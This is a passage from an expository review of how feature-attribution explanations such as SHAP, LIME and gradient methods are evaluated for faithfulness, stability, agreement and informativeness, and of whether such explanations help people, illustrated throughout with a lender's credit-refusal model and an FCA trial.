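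Hooker and colleagues first checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried information about the answer. They ranked the twelve uninformative features first, the worst possible order. As they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features. They took this as a success, but the uninformative features shared noise with the informative ones, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise. Removing them may therefore have taken away something the original model used. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the answer, but not how a particular model uses them.

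Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. They also acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, for example when they form the shape of a bird.

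Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more basic problem with ROAR. In their example, each picture has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the correct label is the colour of the left-hand pixel. An accurate map marks whichever pixel the model relies on. If that is the right-hand pixel, ROAR removes it, and a retrained model can still predict the label from the left-hand one. A map that always marks the left-hand pixel carries no information about the model, but it gets a better score because removing that pixel always destroys the label.

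They then tested whether this happens with real pictures. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the network, so it should not make the heatmap more faithful. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three sets of images. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant that was supposed to be less biased. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, removing a random rectangle that covered half the image cut the retrained network's accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of scattered pixels left it at 71%. A method may therefore score well on ROAR only because its heatmaps highlight large blobs.

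ROAR is of limited use to a lender. The applicant wants to know why the existing model refused her, but ROAR trains a new model on altered records, and that model could refuse her for other reasons.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

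Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. People had found them convincing because they showed the outline of the object.

After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several layers of the model, Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird, and its ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. Whether the method passes the test therefore depends on whether the tester keeps the signs.

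Some researchers went on to use the tests to rank methods, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against. They found that Guided Backprop clearly beat several gradient methods when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the network's output, although it does badly in the randomisation test. They offer two explanations for the conflict:

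- The randomisation test rewards noise. Two maps of unrelated random dots are as different as the similarity measure can expect, so a method that produces meaningless dots gets an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them.
- Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot respond to it, whatever their weights are. A faithful map should mark the grass as unimportant both before and after.

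Their objections show that the amount a heatmap changes is not enough to judge it, since a small change is not necessarily a fault and a large one is not a merit. But a map that stays the same when the whole network is random still fails the check. The check is best used to reject methods, and it also works for simple explanations. If the lender shuffled the repayment records, trained a new model on them and still told everybody "Your income was too low", that explanation would fail too.

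### Models with a known answer

Explanations would be easier to test against known correct answers, so some researchers build artificial cases that have them. The rule that generated the data is an unreliable source of those answers, because a model trained on the data may have learned something else.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by taking the key from the trained model's behaviour. Their image task builds on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with parts such as beaks, wings and tails. They reduce each bird to a silhouette, remove one part at a time and record how much the network's output changes. FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts in its training data so that a network will be familiar with such pictures.

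For tabular data, they trained a network on three features, each with about a hundred possible levels. The true importance of feature j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with feature j one level lower)

They compared this with each method's attributions, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. Plain gradients scored 0.980, and LORE, which derives rules from artificial cases close to the real one, scored 0.784. Integrated Gradients scored 0.642, SHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

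Gradients probably scored best because the test measures a feature's importance by lowering it one small step and recording the change, which is almost the definition of a gradient. SHAP and Integrated Gradients instead compare the case with a distant baseline, which also lowered SHAP's score in the OpenXAI benchmark. The figures are a good reason not to read SHAP values as the effect of a small change, but they do not show that SHAP is 60% faithful.

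The image results are harder to dismiss, because removing a whole part is closer to what these methods are supposed to measure. Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, had the best similarity score, 0.380, and LIME had the worst, 0.293. But LIME came first, with 0.932, on a measure of how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, while Integrated Gradients was close to chance at 0.510. When Miró-Nicolau and colleagues converted the outlines of the birds into sequences of numbers, the method from *RISE* was the most accurate and SHAP scored only 0.007. They conclude that no method is best for every kind of data, and accept that artificial data may be simpler than real cases.

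Researchers can also derive this kind of answer key from models trained on real data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares how SHAP and LIME rank features with how sensitive the model is to each one, and averages the results over a group of models that predict about equally well. On Californian house prices, the rank correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine quality, which the models predict from eleven correlated chemical measurements, it was only 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME. Both methods still did better than random attributions, which scored about zero. The lower scores on the wine data are relevant to lenders because credit records also contain many correlated features, such as income, savings and credit limit.

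### Testing the metrics

Chan and colleagues judge a metric by how often it ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, a rate they call diagnosticity. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the idea to written explanations by editing language models so that researchers know which explanation is faithful. The test is easier to pass when the unfaithful examples are obviously wrong. A metric that can distinguish a SHAP chart from random numbers may still fail to detect that a chart overstates the importance of payment history.

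Some metrics fail much easier tests. A 2025 review, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heatmap that scores better than leading methods on existing metrics. The review also finds that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion rank the same methods differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Tomsett and colleagues, who similarly found that several popular metrics correlate only weakly and that the method one metric ranks highest often ranks last on another. The paper recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

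Shanklin and colleagues prove that such disagreements can occur even without measurement error. They construct a model with four features and a case that scores 20, and compare three explanations of that score. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they use each explanation's two top-ranked features.

| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
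|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The attributions in the top row exactly match how far the score falls when each feature changes alone. But the two features with the highest attributions are the worst pair on both other metrics, because the model's features interact.

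Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that nobody can check an explanation's accuracy without first deciding what it means. For example, SHAP's figure of −40 for the applicant's income is false if it means that a high income would add 40 points. It is true if it means that income accounts for 40 of the 50 points between her and the reference applicant, averaged over every order in which the features could be changed, or that income matters more than payment history. A researcher comparing methods can sensibly report several metrics, but a lender writing to an applicant should know which claim it is making and test that one.

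### Testing the reasons in a refusal letter

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 for writing American refusal notices. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, calculates each factor's Shapley value against an approved reference applicant, and lists the largest contributions as the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing reasons this way is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. The notices are therefore as faithful as possible by that metric, but it remains open whether it is the right metric for a refusal notice.

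They first consider the reference applicant, and favour someone close to the approval threshold because a notice is meant to show a person where she fell short. The bank's procedure allows this, although its published example uses an applicant who is better than 75% of people on every feature.

Interactions between factors are harder to explain. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the credit applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason would. If the lender's figure for credit use is wrong,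 the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking the factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve solves this case but fails in another. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one achieves nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that covers both situations. A lender could name the two factors together as a single reason, but it would first have to find the interaction, which neither a Shapley value nor a single correction is enough to reveal.

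## Whether explanations are stable, agree and carry information

An explanation that a lender has checked for faithfulness may still conflict with other explanations. Two applicants with almost the same record may get different reasons, and one applicant may get different reasons from two explanation methods. Sometimes such a conflict exposes a bad explanation, but often both explanations are true and answer different questions.

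### Stability

An explanation method is stable if its explanations change little when the case changes slightly. The usual measure is the largest change in the explanation divided by the change in the input:

instability at x = maximum over nearby x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is any similar record, φ is the explanation written as a list of numbers, and the bars stand for distance. A lower value is better.

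For the lender's formula the ratio is 20, if the features can vary smoothly between 0 and 1 and the explanation is the gradient. The gradient for income is 30 + 20·H, so an improvement of 0.1 in payment history raises it by 2, which gives a ratio of 2/0.1 = 20. Without the interaction, everyone would have the same gradient and the ratio would be 0. The interaction makes the explanation less stable, but the explanation is still accurate, because a good payment history does increase the effect of income in this lender's formula. The ratio also depends on units, since recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds puts the same two applicants much further apart.

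A low ratio is not a sign of quality by itself. The letter that tells everybody "Your income was too low" gets a perfect 0. A high ratio can have several causes:

- The method relies on random samples, so it gives different answers even for the same application. This is a fault of the explanation.
- The model has a sharp cut-off. If a lender deducts 20 points at the third missed payment, people with two and three missed payments ought to get different explanations.
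- The model is erratic because it has learned accidents in its training data. An explanation that jumps about is then truthful, and the lender should repair the model.

A lender can usually tell why similar applications get different explanations. It can run the explanation method several times on one application to measure the noise, then run the model on many similar applications to see whether the scores jump. If repeated runs agree and the scores change smoothly, but the explanations for similar applications still differ sharply, the method is probably the cause. SHAP explanations can also differ because SHAP mixes in values from reference applicants, so it picks up jumps in the model's scores far from the applicant.

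### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

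Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The last column applies them to the refused applicant, comparing SHAP's values, computed relative to the reference applicant (1,1,1), with narrow LIME's. SHAP's values are −40 for income, 0 for debt and −10 for history, and narrow LIME's are 30, 10 and 0. The measures that need a list of top features use the top two.

| Measure | What it calculates | SHAP and LIME |
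|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features in common | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | share in common and in the same position | 1/2 |
| Sign agreement | share in common and with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | share in common with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of two complete rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

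The zeros are misleading because the two methods agree about income. LIME's +30 means that a higher income would raise her score, and SHAP's −40 means that her low income reduced it. The measure shows a conflict only because it compares a slope with a contribution.

In their main experiment, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on several datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random noise explains little of the disagreement they found. With a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method's ranking was closer to the reverse of the other's than to a match. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, and at least as bad for neural networks as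 for logistic regression. Feature agreement was higher, but on COMPAS this was partly because they compared the top five of only seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three.

For images, explanation methods agreed more when the features were whole regions of a picture than when they were single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP for regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for pixels.

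In the tabular results, plain gradients also agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but this agreement did not hold between the two pairs. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it would be strange for methods that compute different quantities to agree. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features before drawing conclusions from a disagreement.

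That defends the methods, but it doesn't help people who have to choose between them. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants picked SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and the method that multiplies gradients by input values in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how new it was, and about another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Neither kind of reason establishes which explanation is right for that prediction, and relying on intuition means preferring the more plausible explanation.

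The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. It comes from only 14 people who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and two used a metric such as fidelity. The finding is believable, but the sample is too small for the percentage to be a reliable estimate for the profession.

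*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP alone to explain different types of model that make the same predictions. It finds that the explanations can still differ, and attributes this to the type of model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. A lender could then avoid embarrassing conflicts between explanations, but even methods that agree can fail to tell an applicant what to change.

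Bordt and colleagues contrast definitions of an "important" feature, which are not equivalent, with the definitions of a computable function that several people proposed in the 1930s. Those turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they had captured a single idea.

### The reference case and the form of the features

A single method can give different explanations of the same decision when its settings change. Suppose the lender sets SHAP to compare the refused applicant with (0,0,1), a person with a modest income, high debt and a clean history, who scores 20. The applicant scores 30, and SHAP attributes the whole 10-point difference to her low debt and 0 to income and history. The chart then shows no effect from her low income, although it is the only thing she would need to change to get the loan.

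No sensible lender would choose that reference applicant for a refusal letter, but one could get a similar result by accident. A lender whose customers nearly all have modest incomes might use a random sample of them as the reference group, and American rules let lenders compare an applicant with the average of all applicants. If everyone in the sample has a modest income and half have low debt, SHAP gives the applicant +5 for debt and 0 for everything else. The chart correctly shows why she scored slightly better than the lender's typical customer, but it gives no reason for refusing her.

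How the lender formats its data also affects explanations. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used Virginia census records and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They grouped ages into bands, a routine step in preparing data, and trained a new model each time. In some people's explanations, age moved by as much as 20 places in the importance ranking. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Combining racial categories also made race look less important.

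Part of this is how SHAP should behave. Hwang and colleagues explained a different model in each of these tests, and a model given only age bands has less information about age. They also give an example in which the model stays the same and only the explained data change. In that example, age fell from first to fifth place for one person.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tests this second situation more carefully. Patel trained a random forest on American census data and then, without changing the model, replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of its band, using 3, 5 or 10 bands. Patel also reran each method on the original data to measure its noise. SHAP's value for age changed by more than the noise in all six set-ups, with typical changes of 2.4 to 59 times the noise. LIME's did so in only two, largely because LIME was so noisy. The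 order of the features hardly changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same.

Patel also proves that, for SHAP, banding the ages this way is equivalent to explaining the same model for a person of a different age. With three equally wide bands, a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old are both treated as 29.2 years old. SHAP's explanation should therefore change, because the model receives a different input. Patel's results are fairly reassuring for a refusal letter that lists reasons without numbers, though they cover 120 people, one dataset and one banded feature.

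### Retraining with correlated features

Lenders also retrain their models, and retraining can swap the ranks of correlated features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider global rankings, which order features by their importance to the model as a whole. They prove that if features are correlated, no such ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties).

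When two features carry much the same information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Retraining can produce equally good models that rank the two features in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking changes from model to model. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models unless it calls the features equal, in which case it is not complete. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting ties.

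They illustrate the problem with a credit model whose most important feature could be income or the ratio of debt to income, depending on the random seed used in training. They conclude that a refusal notice under American law would change with the seed. That doesn't follow directly from a theorem about global rankings. Even if the notice did change, it would not be false, because the lender has to give the reasons of the model it used. An average over 25 models would describe a procedure the lender never applied. If the reason for a refusal depends on a random seed, the applicant can fairly complain about the model rather than the notice.

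### Why an attribution leaves so much open

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. The loan example shows how this is possible. All three formulas below give the refused applicant a score of 30 and, against the reference applicant (1,1,1), the same SHAP chart: −40 for income, 0 for debt and −10 for history.

| Formula | Her score with a clean history | Her score with a high income |
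|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30·I + 10·D + 20·I·H (the lender's) | 30 | 60, approve |
| 20 + 40·I + 10·D + 10·H | 40 | 70, approve |
| 20 + 20·I + 10·D − 10·H + 40·I·H | 20 | 50, refuse |

A clean history would leave her score unchanged, raise it or lower it, depending on which of the three formulas the lender uses. A high income would get her the loan under two of the formulas but not the third. She cannot tell from the chart which formula the lender uses, however well she understands SHAP.

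The theorem generalises this to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the reference score. It is linear if, in a model that simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Choose any two ways in which the model might behave near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income and a score that falls.
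2. Completeness and linearity restrict only totals and averages. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore behave in either way near the applicant and make up the difference elsewhere, so that the attribution comes out the same.
3. Anyone who sees only the attribution must give the same answer in both cases. If they are more likely to recognise one behaviour, they are equally more likely to mistake the other for it.

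In statistical terms, specificity can be no higher than 1 − sensitivity, which is no better than random guessing. The theorem requires a feature that varies continuously, a reference that extends beyond the applicant's neighbourhood, and a class of models whose outputs can vary freely outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

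Attribution to individual features can fail even for simple functions when the features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features can be enough to cause this failure, and proposes attributions to groups instead. In the loan example, "income and history together: −50" is correct for all three formulas. It avoids falsely implying that each feature has a separate effect, but it doesn't tell the applicant which one to change.

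### Useful advice can require instability

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) found a conflict between stability and recourse. They call an explanation recourse sensitive if it points towards a change the person can manage and that would achieve what they want. They call it robust if it is continuous, meaning it never jumps between neighbouring cases. For any reasonable definition of what the person wants, there are continuous models for which no explanation can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

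Their example is a website that rejects profile photos with too little contrast between the person and the background. Suppose the person must be at least 10 units brighter or darker than the background, and the user can change the difference by at most 12. If the person is 3 units brighter, the user has to make them brighter still, and if they are 3 units darker, the user has to make them darker still. If the difference is 2 units or less, either change works. A continuous explanation has to move from "darker" to "brighter" without a jump, so it must pass through zero somewhere in that middle range. At that point it gives no advice, even though the user has two good options. When Fokkema and colleagues tried LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on a photo with very little contrast, none gave usable advice.

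The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose a lender approves anyone who either pays off their debts or builds up enough savings. Of two similar applicants, one may find repaying slightly easier and the other saving, so the best advice is different for each. Stable advice that told both to do half of each could leave them both without a loan.

The conflict disappears if the approved applications form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two approved applications is also approved. There is then always a single nearest approved application, and it moves smoothly as the applicant's record changes. Linear models have this property, but it is easy to lose. Where the two aims conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. They also suggest giving people a set of options instead of one. This would suit the loan applicants, since both could receive the same letter offering the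 choice to repay or save.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the decision. They start with all the models the person considers possible. The decision rules out the models that would have decided differently, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other cases that was possible before.

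With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible applications and 2⁸ = 256 ways of deciding them all. Knowing that she was refused leaves the applicant with 128. If the lender adds that she would have got the loan with a high income, 64 remain. If she already knew that the lender never marks anyone down for a better record, only 14 sets of decisions would be consistent with her refusal, and the lender's statement about income would reduce them to 8. The same statement leaves her with much less uncertainty in this case because she already knew more about the model.

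If income and debt can instead take any value, the statement tells her about one exact combination of values, and the chance that anybody else has that combination is zero. If the model could give any decision when income or debt differs by a penny, she has learned nothing about any other case. This is why most of the negative results of Günther and colleagues assume continuous data. The results cover four kinds of explanation: gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors, which are rules such as "95% of applicants with an income below £20,000 get the same decision".

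| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions with limited slopes that change at a limited rate; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; GAMs built from such trees | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that is sometimes wrong | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
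| Anchor that is never wrong | | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | trees of any depth; continuous functions | trees of limited depth; functions that change at a limited rate, if the lender also gives the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | | trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The nearest counterfactual is informative because the applicant can infer from it that every application closer to their own would also be refused. However, the programs that lenders would use to find counterfactuals usually search by trial and error and can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

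The result for GAMs holds even though SHAP recovers each curve's contribution exactly, because SHAP does so only at the applicant's own values. A curve built from unlimited trees can jump immediately on either side of those values. Günther and colleagues prove that a method that is uninformative in this way remains so after any finite number of explanations.

### What the theorems mean for ordinary credit models

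These results concern what a class of models could do, and a particular lender's model may have much milder problems. Traditional scorecards and logistic regressions avoid the problems almost entirely because they are linear, apart from the final step in logistic regression that turns the total into a probability. Attributions therefore describe them correctly, and their approved applications form a convex region. For a GAM, the lender can easily remedy the problems by showing people the curves.

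SHAP counts as informative for boosted trees because their depth is limited, but it may carry very little information about them. A model with 500 trees of six levels is equivalent to a single tree with up to 3,000 levels. The proof that SHAP is informative for such a tree uses a sample of about 2³⁰⁰⁰ cases, far more than any lender could collect. Under the definition, an explanation is informative if it carries any information at all. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much it carries to future work.

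Some lenders require that the score never fall when income rises. This rule excludes the most alarming cases in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because the applicant knows that a higher income can't hurt her, but she still doesn't know whether a small rise would help. The lender's formula and the second formula in the table above both satisfy such a rule for every feature, yet she can't tell from the SHAP chart whether a clean history is worth 0 or 10 points to her.

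Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, including one on credit approval data with small neural networks that were about 80% accurate. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test on every dataset, while gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

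Part of this experiment was unfair to SHAP. To decide whether a feature should go up or down, Bilodeau and colleagues treated a large positive attribution as a reason to increase it. By that rule, SHAP's −40 for the refused applicant's income would mean she should earn less. Anyone who can see that her income is low would conclude that she should earn more. This probably explains why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was the lowest value of every feature, since no one's values can then be below the baseline. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every possible way of reading the attributions.

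The theorems limit what an applicant can infer from an explanation, but not what the lender can find out by running its model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a model's output can't change too quickly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether it is sensitive to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%. A lender could use such runs to tell the applicant how far her other details could change before the lender's advice stopped working, as Günther and colleagues propose in their work on explanation cards. She would have to trust the lender's account, because she has no access to the model and people can deliberately manipulate explanations.

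## Whether explanations help people

An applicant can read a letter that accurately describes a lender's model and still misunderstand the model. Researchers can find out what she understood only by asking her or watching what she does next. Experiments that do this have had mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

### What the experiments measure

| Outcome | Usual measurement | Example from lending |
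|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | People predict its output for a new case, or for a changed version of an old one. | Would a clean payment history have got the applicant the loan? |
| Noticing errors | People see some wrong outputs and say which ones they would challenge. | Does she notice that the lender used an old payslip? |
| Appropriate reliance | People decide alone, see the model's advice and decide again. | Does a loan officer follow the model only when it is right? |
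| Better decisions | Researchers compare people who have the model's help with people alone and with the model alone. | Do the officer and the model together choose better borrowers? |
| Detecting discrimination | People judge the fairness of a model that researchers have made biased. | Does anyone notice that the model deducts points for race? |
| Satisfaction and trust | People fill in rating scales. | Was the letter clear, and does she trust the lender's system? |

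Researchers often call the first outcome simulatability. Lipton used that word for a model whose calculations a person can work through, but in experiments it usually means that people can predict the output by any method. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues argue that counting correct predictions can mislead, and they tried an alternative, Loss in Value, with 69 participants. Loss in Value treats a wrong prediction as worse if the AI rated the predicted option much lower than the one it chose. Similarly, someone who guesses that the refused applicant scored 35 understands the lender's model better than someone who guesses 80, though a simple count marks both as wrong.

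Reliance needs two measures, because a person can follow a model too little or too much:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches to the model's correct answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the model was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps their own correct answer / cases where the person was first right and the model was wrong

Suppose a loan officer's first answer is wrong and the model's is right in 20 cases, while hers is right and the model's is wrong in another 10. Without explanations, she switches to the right answer in 12 of the 20 and keeps the right answer in 8 of the 10, so her RAIR is 60% and her RSR is 80%. With explanations, she switches in 16 and keeps her answer in only 4, so her RAIR rises to 80% and her RSR falls to 40%. A researcher who reported only RAIR would conclude that the explanations helped, even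 though she gets 20 of the 30 cases right either way.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explains an AI's advice in conversation. People who found the explanations useful, or who trusted the system more, were more likely to correct their own mistakes by following the AI's advice (RAIR), but less likely to keep their own correct answers when the AI was wrong (RSR). The two effects cancelled out. People who did better on an objective test of which features mattered also relied on the AI more, but they performed better with it.

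Researchers say that a person and a model have synergy only if they perform better together than either does alone. For example, if a loan officer is right 70% of the time alone, the model 85% and the two together 80%, the model has helped the officer, but the lender would do better to use the model alone.

### The first warnings

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

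That result counts against having lenders publish a readable formula so that people can catch its mistakes. It is less of a problem for Rudin, whose interpretable models are meant largely for analysts and other experts with time to study them.

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation by asking people to predict a model's output. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model that used tabular data, and a method based on similar past examples helped them predict how the output would change if the input changed. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not show which ones had helped.

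In the same year, Buçinca and colleagues questioned the prediction task itself. They compared how well people predicted an AI's output from its explanations with how well they made decisions about the nutritional content of meals using the AI. Results on the prediction task did not carry over to the decisions. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict performance either, even when the ratings were about the same decisions. So a volunteer who can predict what the loan model would do may still be no better at deciding who should get a loan.

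In 2021, Bansal and colleagues studied people working with AI systems on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. They chose systems about as accurate as the participants so that person and AI each had a fair chance of correcting the other. People did better with the AI's advice. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Carton, Mei and Resnick reached a similar conclusion in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, which used social media posts and an unreliable model.

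### A trial with credit decisions

Most of these tasks have little in common with being turned down for credit. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) used a much closer one in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They asked 8,860 British adults to imagine that they had applied for a credit card. Everyone judged the same five decisions, three of them wrongful refusals, chose whether to accept or challenge each one, and earned money for correct answers.

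Belton and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of letter:

- The data list showed all the information available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. It did not say which items the algorithm had used.
- The feature list showed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt.
- The combined letter showed the items used, with the details from both lists.
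- The last letter added the exact decision rule to the combined letter. In one example from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule accepts anyone with no new debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

The table gives the percentage of people who judged each decision correctly with the data list, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored. The last two rows report opinions.

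| | Data list | Feature list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based too heavily on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| "The information was sufficient" | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
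| "I am confident I could challenge an error" | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Nearly everyone spotted the false data, a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. The groups differed when the rule itself was bad. In one refusal, the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000. About half the people who saw the data list challenged the refusal, compared with 31% of those who saw the rule.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see a rule check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is good. The design supports this, since the last two letters differ only in whether they include the rule. Adding the rule cut correct challenges from 71% to 59% where the algorithm relied too heavily on one feature, and from 36% to 31% where it ignored a relevant one.

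The data list may have succeeded for another reason. All participants could see the applicant's income in a separate profile, but only the data list put that income beside the average for past applicants, £43,166. The other letters left out income because the algorithm had not used it. They may have failed partly because they did not mention this fact in the applicant's favour. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence such as "We did not consider your income" to the letter with the rule.

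It is also debatable whether all three refusals were wrong. Belton and colleagues counted a refusal as wrong if it conflicted with their own simplified predictions of who would miss a payment. In the case of overreliance on one feature, the applicant earned £180,000, but debt collection accounts had been opened against them. A cautious lender might refuse such a person, so someone who accepted the refusal was not obviously making a mistake.

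Even so, the trial is a problem for laws that rely on descriptions of a model. The feature list resembles the principal reasons that American lenders must give, and the rule is close to the "logic involved" in the GDPR. Both worked well enough when the data was wrong, but neither helped people question a bad rule. Selbst and Barocas had argued that people need to know why a rule exists before they can judge it, and none of the four letters gave the reason for the rule.

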